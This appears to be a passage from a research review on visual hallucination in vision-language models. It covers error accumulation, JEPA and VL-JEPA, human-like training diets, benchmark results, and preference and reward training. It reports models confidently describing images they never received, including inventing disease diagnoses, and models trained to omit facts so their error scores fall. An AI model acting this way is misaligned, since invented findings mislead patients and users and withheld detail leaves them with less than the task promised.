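If each word has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-word answer is entirely correct 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a 300-word answer only 5% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the figure for 100 words to 90%, but a long enough answer would still almost always contain an error.

The sum is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Suppose that mistakes come in runs of five instead of singly. The model still gets 1% of its words wrong, but a run now starts at only 0.2% of words, and about 82% of 100-word answers contain no mistake. Recovery makes an even larger difference. If a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each word, and one that is off track gets back with probability $c$, then the probability of being off track settles at

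$$\frac{e}{e+c}$$

For $e$ = 1% and $c$ = 20%, this is about 5%, however long the text becomes. Without recovery, it would reach 63% by the hundredth word and keep rising. A model that reasons before it answers has room to discard a bad step. A model writing a plain caption has less room, because a bench it has already mentioned stays in the caption.

In a test of mPLUG-Owl by Li and colleagues, the share of named objects that were absent from the image doubled when the captions became nearly three times as long. This result fits neither the simple formula nor the most optimistic reply to it. If errors were independent and equally likely throughout, as the formula assumes, longer captions would more often contain at least one absent object, but the share of absent objects would stay the same. Early mistakes may have led to later ones, as LeCun's argument suggests. Or the model may have named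 the obvious objects first and then small ones in the background, which are harder to see.

The argument also can't explain errors in very short answers. POPE asks for only a yes or no, so there is no earlier text in which errors could build up, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B got about 14% of the questions wrong in one published test. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to misjudged answers and rewards for guessing, which can affect an answer of any length.

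### Predicting representations instead of pixels

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns by predicting the representation, or embedding, of a missing or future part of its input, rather than the part itself.

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel must guess the position of every blade of grass when a ball rolls across a lawn, which is impossible and mostly useless. If it only has to predict a representation of the next frame, the encoder can leave out the grass and keep the ball. AMI Labs explains its own approach by saying that prediction has worked extremely well for language, but much of what a camera records is unpredictable.

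*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) sets out the training for a single image. The image is cut into patches, some of them hidden. One encoder, $f$, represents the visible patches, $x_C$. A second encoder, $\bar{f}$, represents the whole image $x$ and so supplies the right answers. A predictor, $g$, receives the visible patches' representations and the position $p_j$ of a hidden patch, and predicts that patch's representation. The penalty is the average squared distance over the set $T$ of hidden patches:

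$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \big\lVert g(f(x_C), p_j) - \bar{f}(x)^{(j)} \big\rVert^2$$

If the encoders gave every patch the same list of numbers, every prediction would be perfect, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers prevent this failure, called collapse, with methods such as making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, or adding a penalty that keeps the outputs for different inputs apart.

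A squared penalty has another weakness when several outcomes are possible. Suppose a video stops as a walker reaches a fork in the path. She is equally likely to go left, represented as (1, 0), or right, represented as (−1, 0). A model that always predicts "left" has a penalty of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. A model that predicts the midpoint, (0, 0), has a penalty of 1 either way. Training therefore favors the midpoint, which may represent something that never happens. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* argues that this makes the method a poor fit for text, where a sentence can continue in many incompatible ways. The method works better where the average of the likely outcomes is itself a sensible answer.

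What the model can learn also depends on the target. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a JEPA whose target is a single video frame gets no information about velocity from that target, whatever encoder it uses. A photograph of a ball in midair looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. The researchers confirmed the problem in published models and fixed it by representing position and motion separately, which also improved planning.

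### What V-JEPA can predict and plan

Meta's V-JEPA models apply the method to video, hiding regions in both space and time. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that the first of these models did especially well on tasks that depend on fine details of motion, where large models trained on still images fell short. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that it recognizes actions that depend on motion with 77.3% accuracy. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version of the model could plan movements for real robot arms without training on the specific task.

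These results concern prediction and planning, and they have limits. Given video of people cooking and allowed five predictions of what they would do one second later, V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7% on a measure of how often the right action was among them. For ten seconds later, the score was 8.2%. The distant future is harder for anyone to predict, but the drop is a reminder that a world model's errors can still grow. A planner that feeds one prediction into the next can accumulate mistakes, much as a model that generates text can. V-JEPA 2 also did little better than chance on many parts of IntPhys 2, a test with pairs of videos that differ in whether they break the laws of physics, while people get nearly all of them right.

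*JEPA-WAM* (2026), a paper on robot control, cites an analysis by Alrasheed and colleagues in which video models that predict representations were more robust to damaged pixels and hidden objects than models that reconstruct the pixels.

None of this is evidence about hallucination, because V-JEPA models are vision encoders and don't write text. Researchers can run POPE or CHAIR only after connecting the encoder to a model that does. The newest version, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), may be better suited to this because it focuses on dense features, which represent each part of an image separately. A VLM usually takes in a separate representation of each patch, so improving these features is more likely to affect its answers.

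### VL-JEPA on hallucination tests

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to answering questions. It describes a vision-language model that predicts the representation of an answer instead of its words. A V-JEPA 2 encoder, kept fixed during training, represents the image or video. A predictor built from eight layers of a small Llama language model combines this representation with the question and outputs a single list of 1,536 numbers. A text encoder turns the correct answer into a list of the same length, and training moves the prediction closer to that list and away from the lists for other questions' answers. A separate decoder can turn the prediction into text when needed.

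Chen and colleagues give the example of asking what happens if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers, but they have no words in common, so a model that learns word by word has to treat them as separate targets. A text encoder can place them close together, so one prediction can match both.

Chen and colleagues tested VL-JEPA on POPE and on a successor, POPEv2. The table compares its accuracy with that of some ordinary VLMs. The team ran the SmolVLM models themselves and took the other scores from earlier papers.

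| Model | POPE | POPEv2 |
|---|---|---|
| VL-JEPA (1.6 billion parameters) | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | – | 91.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | – | 79.4% |

VL-JEPA does about as well on POPE as LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that writes word by word, and a little worse than SmolVLM-2B, which is closer to it in size. That is respectable for a model trained with a new method, and Chen and colleagues claim only comparable performance, but it is not a reduction in hallucination. POPEv2 gives a less clear ranking, since a 2-billion-parameter model beats a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family by 12 points. Such a large advantage for the smaller model suggests that something besides perception, perhaps a bias toward yes or no, affects the scores.

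The researchers also test VL-JEPA in an unusual way. They encode each candidate answer and choose the one closest to the model's prediction. Because the model doesn't write an answer, it can't mention an object that nobody asked about. If LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is right, the benefit should be largest in long descriptions, which POPE doesn't test.

A controlled comparison in the same paper comes closer to the evidence needed. Chen and colleagues trained a JEPA and an ordinary VLM with the same vision encoder, data and number of training steps. After 15 million examples, the JEPA scored 14.8 on CIDEr for video captions and the VLM scored 7.1. In classification, the JEPA's top five labels included the right one 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the VLM. The JEPA also had half as many trainable parameters. This is good evidence that predicting representations can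 be an efficient way to learn. However, CIDEr gave a higher score to the caption with the invented bench in the example from Rohrbach and colleagues. The comparison would have tested hallucination if it had also counted the absent objects mentioned in each model's captions.

Predicting in a space of meanings is also risky because false answers can lie close to true ones. Chen and colleagues tested the text encoder on sets of three descriptions, two accurate and one with a changed detail. The encoder passed if the two accurate descriptions were closer to each other than either was to the false one, which would happen by chance a third of the time. The encoder from the version tested on POPE passed 90.9% of the time when the false description replaced an object, 68.5% when it replaced an attribute, and 47.4% when it replaced a relation. When the false description swapped two objects, as in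 "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup", the encoder passed 29.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% for CLIP's text encoder. A model that picks the nearest answer could therefore be unlikely to invent objects but still get their relations wrong.

VL-JEPA's clearest advantage is in understanding change. In one test, a model is shown a scene before and after an action and must choose which of four video clips shows that action. VL-JEPA was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best ordinary VLM in the comparison. Language models working from written captions did no better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

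### AMI Labs and World Labs

AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion in seed funding in March 2026. Several of VL-JEPA's authors had joined the company, but it had no product or research results of its own yet, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would not release a product within three months, as a typical startup might. In September, its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting.

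In its statement of aims, AMI Labs describes systems that understand the real world, remember, plan, and are controllable and safe, but it doesn't mention hallucination. Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) write in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* that AMI's partner Nabla, a healthcare company that LeBrun co-founded, will get first access to the models and hopes to use them for "safe, auditable" AI agents. That product doesn't exist yet, and Nabla has a stake in it.

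LeCun's own claim about safety is about control. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes an interview in which he said that people can give such models goals and that the models can do nothing except accomplish them. Even if he is right, a model could still misperceive its surroundings. For example, a robot with the goal of clearing a table could plan well around a cup that isn't there.

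World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, has released more. It already offered Marble, a tool for making 3D scenes, and on September 1, 2026 it opened early access to a new model. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a system that takes one or more pictures of a place and generates views of it from any other position. The company uses "world model" to mean almost the opposite of what AMI Labs means by it. Atlas generates visual detail, while a JEPA is meant to ignore detail it can't predict.

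Atlas has to fill in what its input images don't show. From one picture of a robot, it generates the robot's back, and it adds a lawn beside a swimming pool. World Labs calls this imagination and says that "the more it sees, the less it imagines." In one demonstration, Atlas produced an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden. The garden was accurate, but everything around it was made up. With a second photograph, the cottage next to the garden was also accurate, but the house to the left was still made up. A third photograph, of the real house, made the whole scene accurate.

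The invented house is useful to a film designer, but if a VLM reported it as a fact about the photograph, it would be a visual hallucination. The demonstration shows that more views can reduce the amount of invented detail, though a person asking about one photograph usually has no others to give. A good world model might even make hallucinations harder to notice, because its additions fit the rest of the scene.

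### A developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or color. Their vision improves over years, and some scientists think starting with poor vision is useful. Children born with cataracts who have them removed later can have lasting trouble recognizing how the parts of a thing fit together, perhaps because they missed some of the usual progression.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, also started image classifiers on childlike visual input. They used decades of experiments on people to estimate how sharpness, contrast and color vision develop from birth to age 25, then altered the training images to match the network's simulated age. In one version, each pass through the images represents two months of life, so 150 passes cover the 25 years.

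The color step is the simplest. If $S_t$ is color sensitivity at age $t$, from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood, the network sees

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\, I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\, I_{\text{color}}$$

At a sensitivity of 0.25, for example, every pixel is three parts gray and one part color. To imitate 20/600 vision, the method blurs a 100-pixel-wide image by spreading each point over about 4 pixels, and it gradually reduces this blur as the network's simulated age increases. To simulate limited contrast sensitivity, it splits the image into patterns of light and dark, from broad areas to fine detail, and deletes any pattern weaker than a threshold that falls with age.

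The researchers then measured shape bias with pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as an airplane with elephant skin. These are similar to the hairless cat in the shortcut argument. Adults classify such pictures by shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network trained on sharp images did so 34% of the time. The version of the diet that favored accuracy raised this to 70%, and also raised accuracy at naming ordinary objects from 63% to 65%. A more demanding version reached 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the most extreme version reached 90%.

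Earlier work had mostly credited blur for the shape bias. When Lu and colleagues tried each part of the diet separately, blur alone gave a shape bias of only 41%, while contrast alone gave 73%, close to the 85% for all three together. Their explanation is that strong, broad patterns carry an object's overall form and weak ones mostly carry texture, so removing the weak ones leaves the network mostly with shape. The shape bias was also weaker when a network received the same alterations in random order instead of in order of age.

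On images heavily degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, the network trained on the diet was about twice as accurate as the standard network. For problems such as compression, it was three to four times as accurate. Under one strong adversarial attack, the diet raised accuracy from 11% to 39%. Networks trained specifically to resist such attacks did well against related attacks, but they were only about half as accurate as the diet-trained network under a kind of random noise.

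All of these networks name objects rather than write descriptions, so the experiments did not measure false statements in descriptions. A further test on IllusionBench is suggestive. Its scenes are arranged so that their elements form the outline of something unrelated. The network trained on the most extreme version of the diet recognized the hidden shape in 36% of the pictures, compared with 9% for the standard network, 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two are VLMs that are now several generations old. The network also named the background scene in only 20% of cases, against about 60% for other models. A network that relies less on the setting might be less likely to report an absent mouse because the picture contains a laptop.

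The same result could also suggest that a preference for shape makes hallucination more likely. IllusionBench counts the hidden shape as the right answer, but if the trees and rocks in a landscape form the outline of a cat and a VLM describes the picture as containing a cat, CHAIR would count the cat as an invented object. People see faces in clouds for a similar reason, but they usually know that the face isn't there. A classifier with a strong preference for shape can't make that distinction.

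### Learning from things that move

A baby's view, unlike a collection of photographs, is also continuous. Objects turn, come closer and pass behind each other. In 2019 the neuroscientists Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed that human vision makes such sequences easier to predict through what they called perceptual straightening. If each video frame is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, the video traces a jagged path through that space, and the brain seems to turn it into a straighter one.

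If $z_1, z_2, z_3$ represent three consecutive frames, the bend in the path is the angle between the step from $z_1$ to $z_2$ and the step from $z_2$ to $z_3$. The bend is 90 degrees for the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the next point can't be predicted from the path. The bend is zero for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and a model can predict (3, 0) by repeating the last step. Researchers at MIT reported in 2023 that classifiers trained to resist adversarial images had straighter paths than ordinary classifiers. This connected straightness, a human-like property, with robustness, but not with accurate descriptions.

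Thomas Serre's group at Brown University has since tried to find out which kind of training makes a network rely on the same parts of an image as people do. In a talk at MIT, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) describes ClickMe, an online game in which players paint over the parts of a picture that would best help a partner recognize it. About 12,000 people produced half a million maps of these parts. The maps seem to mark what matters for recognition, since other people could recognize a briefly shown picture from the 1–4% of its pixels ranked most important.

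For years, more accurate classifiers also matched the human maps better. That trend has reversed among the most accurate recent ones, many of which rely on scattered bits of background. Serre's group corrected this with a method it calls harmonization, which penalizes networks during training for relying on different pixels than people do. The harmonized networks matched people much better and became slightly more accurate. They also withstood larger adversarial changes, though not as large as those withstood by networks trained for that purpose.

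Serre wants a network to arrive at the human result by itself, through better experience, instead of copying it as harmonization does. The later part of the work tests this. The group used phone videos of people walking around everyday objects to generate smooth sequences in which the view rotates or moves closer, then trained one small network on several tasks. Training it to name the objects improved its accuracy but hardly changed how closely it matched people. Training it to fill in randomly hidden patches lowered its accuracy without improving the match. Training it to predict the next frame clearly improved the match, and the improvement carried over to ordinary photographs in ImageNet.

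This supports part of LeCun's case, since the network became more human-like by predicting what comes next, with no human judgments in that stage of training. It gives less support to the design of JEPA, because Serre reports the improvement whether the network predicted pixels or representations. Predicting the future seems to have mattered more than the form of the prediction. He also calls the results very preliminary, because they come from one network and about 60 kinds of object. They measure which parts of an image a classifier attends to, and studies of gaze have already shown that a model can attend to the right place and still misreport what is there.

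### Whether more natural pictures are enough

AligNet's researchers found that a simpler way to imitate human experience, choosing ordinary photographs that reflect the things that matter in people's lives, did not by itself give a model human-like similarity judgments. This is one reason they used human answers.

Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The standard network had a shape bias of only 34% after training on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories chosen for their importance to people. Training on the same images, shown first in low contrast and then gradually more clearly, produced a bias of up to 90%. So the way objects are shown to a model may matter more than which objects they are. If Serre's early result holds up, what the model has to predict about the objects may also matter more.

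The diet still isn't a substitute for AligNet. Shape bias shows which features a network uses to name an airplane, while similarity judgments show whether it places the airplane nearer to a bird or a bus. A network could develop a human-like shape bias without making human-like similarity judgments. Neither kind of training changes the text from which a VLM's language model learned to expect a mouse beside a laptop. Of the proposals here, only LeCun's would reduce the role of that text, and VL-JEPA, its first test on questions about absent objects, still started from a language model's layers.

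## Tests of released models and the remedies now in use

Most of the experiments on human-like perception used small or old models, and a remedy that helps LLaVA-1.5 may have few errors left to correct in a current model. Until recently, even leading models struggled to read an analog clock or count the items in a picture, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*. The strongest models of 2026 usually get simple visual questions right but still make mistakes that few people would make.

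### Easy questions, answered consistently

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that aren't steaming. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other questions contain only text.

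The Google researchers wrote the questions in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each original had to be simple, and a wrong answer to it had to look absurd. At least one of five models available in May and June 2026 had to fail it at least once in four tries. Models therefore probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions than on these.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best of these scores, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

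Rare, scattered errors would produce much of that drop. If each answer has a 0.97 probability of being right and errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The lower score matters to anyone who wants to give a model a long series of easy tasks, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a separate weakness.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This suggests the models had more trouble getting facts from the picture than drawing conclusions from them. However, "visual perception" describes the kind of question, so a wrong count of mugs could come from the encoder, the adapter or the language model. If a standard VLM counts the mugs correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, the difference must arise after the encoder, when the language model picks its words partly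 at random. Weak visual evidence would make such errors more likely, so a better encoder might still help.

### Counting and depth

Models do much worse on the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which were collected at ByteDance. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 65.6%, even though it had three tries at each question and needed to be right only once. The researchers kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly and models couldn't answer it from the text alone. They then removed the questions that models had already mastered. Because the remaining questions target known weak spots, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of about a third is weak evidence of how often it misreads ordinary pictures.

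Counting was among the models' weakest skills. None answered more than 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on distinguishing fine details. Vision is still improving from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on counting and 65.4% on color, up from 10.7% and 37.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested three leading models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and sorted the failures by cause. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of them, and the most common misreading was misjudging depth. Only 7.4% came from the way the model interacted with the screen, and none of those came from clicking in the wrong place. Seeing the result of a move didn't solve the problem, because the models misread the result too. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon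 failed 153. Misreading accounted for 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures, so GPT-6 Astra did better mainly because it misread the screen less often.

These results leave plenty of room for perception to improve. They are less informative about invented objects, because a model can misjudge the distance to a block without inventing the block.

### Mirages

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford wrote 200 questions about pictures and put them to models without supplying the pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, including art, street scenes and medical scans. On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing pictures with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the sort that testers often use, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers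 call these imaginary pictures mirages.

Some of the descriptions included license plate numbers. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that were missing, it named diseases far more often than normal findings. The diseases included melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a system like this could still report cancer.

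Models can also score well on visual tests this way. Asadi and colleagues measured how much of a model's accuracy survives without the images:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Across six widely used tests, each of four models' mirage scores averaged 70% to 80%. Some of this is luck, since random guessing would score 20% on the microscopy test, which offers five options, and one of the radiology tests consists of yes-or-no questions. But 43.8% is well above chance, so many answers must be guessable from the wording of the questions, or the models had seen some of them in training.

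The most striking result came from a small language model that cannot process images. The researchers fine-tuned it on more than 570,000 questions from a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. No released model did this, and the VLMs and radiologists had not had the same practice with the test. The result is strong evidence that the test's questions contain clues to their answers, but it doesn't show much about how well the VLMs see.

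The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each of three tests. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, worse than guessing. The lower score understates how well the model can read the images, because the filter keeps only questions whose wording led all three models to a wrong answer.

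GPT-5.1 also did worse on most kinds of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Test designers often use that instruction to find questions that don't require the image, so they may miss many such questions.

### Why misreading and mirages need different remedies

Better representations could prevent some of the errors a model makes about an image it has received, such as miscounting mugs. They would not help when the image is missing, because even an encoder that matched human perception perfectly would have nothing to represent. The model has to detect that there is no image and report it. Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess is more relevant to this failure than the shortcut argument.

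*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages to training data that never contain absent or mismatched images. A model that has never had to deal with a missing picture may fill the gap with the pictures that its training data make likely. If $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $v$ a possible picture, then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_v p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)$$

where $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely the training data make each picture, given the question. Suppose that 60% of the training pictures that go with questions about moles show a melanoma. A model that fills the gap in this way will tend to diagnose melanoma when there is no picture, although most moles are harmless. Pictures tend to enter training data because they are noteworthy, which could explain why the imaginary scans show so much disease.

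More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Across ten subjects, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. In the subjects at the low end, a model can answer almost as accurately without the image, so training on those questions does little to teach it to use the image.

Models released since the Stanford tests may be better at noticing missing information. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on a hallucination test with missing context, compared with a previous best of 80.8%, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes the model's system card (Anthropic's published report on its tests). The score covers missing context in general, so it isn't a direct measure of mirages.

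### Preference training

A common remedy for hallucinations about images the model has been given is to train it on pairs of descriptions of the same image, one faithful and one that includes, for example, a bench that isn't there. The model learns to favor the faithful one. People or other AI models choose the better description, but they judge only whether the words fit the picture, so the method uses no data on how people see. Contrastive fine-tuning on altered images instead compares two images with the same text.

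The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $y^+$ be the faithful description and $y^-$ the false one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a description, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before the training. The penalty for one pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

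The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ is often 0.1. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training makes the faithful description ten times as likely and the false one a tenth as likely, the penalty falls to 0.49. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can reduce it by making the false description less likely without making the faithful one more likely.

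*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) applied this to LLaVA-1.5-7B with about 8,000 pairs. One version used plain DPO. In another, two AI models first checked the pairs, LLaVA rewrote some of those that failed, and the penalty required a larger gap when the false description contained a more serious error. Coverage, in the table, measures how much of the image's content the descriptions mention.

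| Measure | Original | Plain DPO | Checked pairs and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR per caption | 53.0% | 37.7% | 36.0% |
| CHAIR per object | 15.7% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| Coverage | 51.7% | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| POPE F1, adversarial setting | 84.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

Plain DPO achieved most of the reduction in caption hallucinations. The severity adjustment can hardly have mattered, because with the researchers' settings it changes the number inside $\sigma$ by at most 0.05.

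Results on POPE did not improve. The published precision and recall imply that LLaVA wrongly confirmed 8.9% of the absent objects before training and 8.5% after training with checked pairs. It also missed slightly more of the objects that were present after this training. The training changed what the model mentions when it describes a picture much more than its answers to questions about particular objects. The experiment used one base model and no repeated runs, so the differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

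The way researchers make the pairs can matter a great deal. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026), the model captions an image several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A judge model compares these pictures with the original and lists what they share with it. Guided by this list, the model writes eight descriptions, and the judge picks a well-grounded one and a poorly grounded one as the pair.

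The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses that contained a hallucination fell from 51.3% to 4.0% on one test. Part of the improvement came from using the model's own wording. The average hallucination score across two tests was 3.7 when LLaVA generated the candidate descriptions and 11.2 to 16.0 when other vision-language models did.

The benefit was much smaller on more recent models, which made fewer such errors to begin with. The same average fell from 9.5 to 8.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.7 to 6.8 for InternVL3.5-8B. The main comparison also leaves out coverage, so it can't show whether the trained models described less. But LLaVA improved on three general visual question-answering tests, which shorter descriptions alone would not explain.

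### Better encoders without human perceptual data

Preference training can also improve the vision encoder itself. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each VLM on 20,000 examples. One copy learned to reproduce the good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the other learned from pairs of good and bad answers (DPO). The researchers then removed the vision encoder from each copy, trained a simple classifier on its output, and tested it on ImageNet. The DPO version was more accurate by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of encoder and language model and by 2.0 in another.

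The complete VLMs showed a similar pattern. With one encoder, DPO had an advantage of 4.2 points on questions about charts and text in images and 2.4 points on other strongly visual questions, but made little difference on questions that depend mostly on knowledge.

A likely reason is that the two answers in a pair often differ in a visual detail. In one example, both answers say a window has curtains, but one calls them white and the other says they have a floral pattern. To favor the right answer, the model has to use the part of the picture that shows the curtains. Song and colleagues found that with DPO, the training signal reaching the encoder was more concentrated on relevant regions.

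Nam and Jeong found a smaller gain when they compared their trained encoder with the original LLaVA encoder. With eight training examples per ImageNet category, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. The trained encoder's patches were also slightly better for identifying which object occupies each part of a picture.

Song and colleagues then used preference training to prepare encoders for new VLMs. It took 18 hours on eight graphics processors, less than 1% of the computation of ordinary encoder training. A mid-sized SigLIP2 encoder prepared this way did better in a VLM than the largest SigLIP2 encoder. Unlike AligNet, preference training needs no human similarity judgments and takes place inside the VLM, so the encoder learns what the language model needs to choose the right words. Human-aligned encoders would have to do better than this to justify collecting the human data. The ImageNet gains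 don't show how much of the drop in hallucinations comes from the encoder.

### Fewer errors by saying less

The slight fall in coverage after DPO is a mild case of a wider problem. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several forms of reinforcement learning that give one reward to a whole description. The descriptions became more accurate but much less informative. When prompted for details, the original model gave an average of 41.6 facts per description, compared with 31.7 and 24.3 after training with two of these methods.

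Suppose a model writes "A laptop sits on the desk, a mouse lies beside it, and a lamp stands behind them", and there is no mouse. A single low reward for the whole sentence discourages the true statements about the laptop and the lamp along with the false one. If the labels don't cover lamps, the model also gets no reward for mentioning one correctly, so leaving lamps out is safer.

Long and colleagues addressed both causes. They labeled 5,000 photographs for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object, twice as many kinds as COCO covers, and rewarded each clause separately. To judge the results, they combined the hallucination rate $h$ (CHAIR per object) and the share $c$ of present objects that the model mentions:

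$$\text{caption score} = \frac{2(1-h)\,c}{(1-h)+c}$$

The score combines hallucination rate and coverage, so a model would score 51% if 4% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated and it mentioned 35% of those present. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.2% on COCO photographs, with a hallucination rate of 15.1% and coverage of 64.3%. Training with one reward per description lowered the score to between 51.8% and 66.5%, depending on the method. Training with a separate reward for each clause raised it to 79.6%, with a hallucination rate of 13.4% and coverage of 73.7%.

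Most of that improvement is in coverage. On another set of images, the hallucination rate hardly changed (from 4.9% to 4.8%), while coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. The trained model reports more of what is in the images but makes errors at about the same rate.

The researchers also found a way to improve accuracy without training. When the original model wrote a description of a picture before answering questions about it, its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 86.9%. The trained model reached 87.4% with the same procedure.

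### What companies disclose

Song and colleagues name Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 among the language models whose developers have used DPO or related preference methods, though this doesn't show how much of that training involved images.

It is unclear whether any company has used human similarity judgments, gaze or brain recordings to train a released VLM, because developers disclose little about their training data. Anthropic has not published the composition of Claude Fable 5's training data, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a page by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools. The training summary in the newer system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Google is an obvious candidate because its researchers helped develop AligNet, but publishing aligned research models does not show that it used the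 method in Gemini.

Outsiders could not determine whether a developer had used human judgments in training just by testing the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to human agreement on the odd-one-out task without AligNet training, so a high score would not prove that a developer had used them. Downloadable weights would not show this either, since they contain the result of the training but no record of the data.
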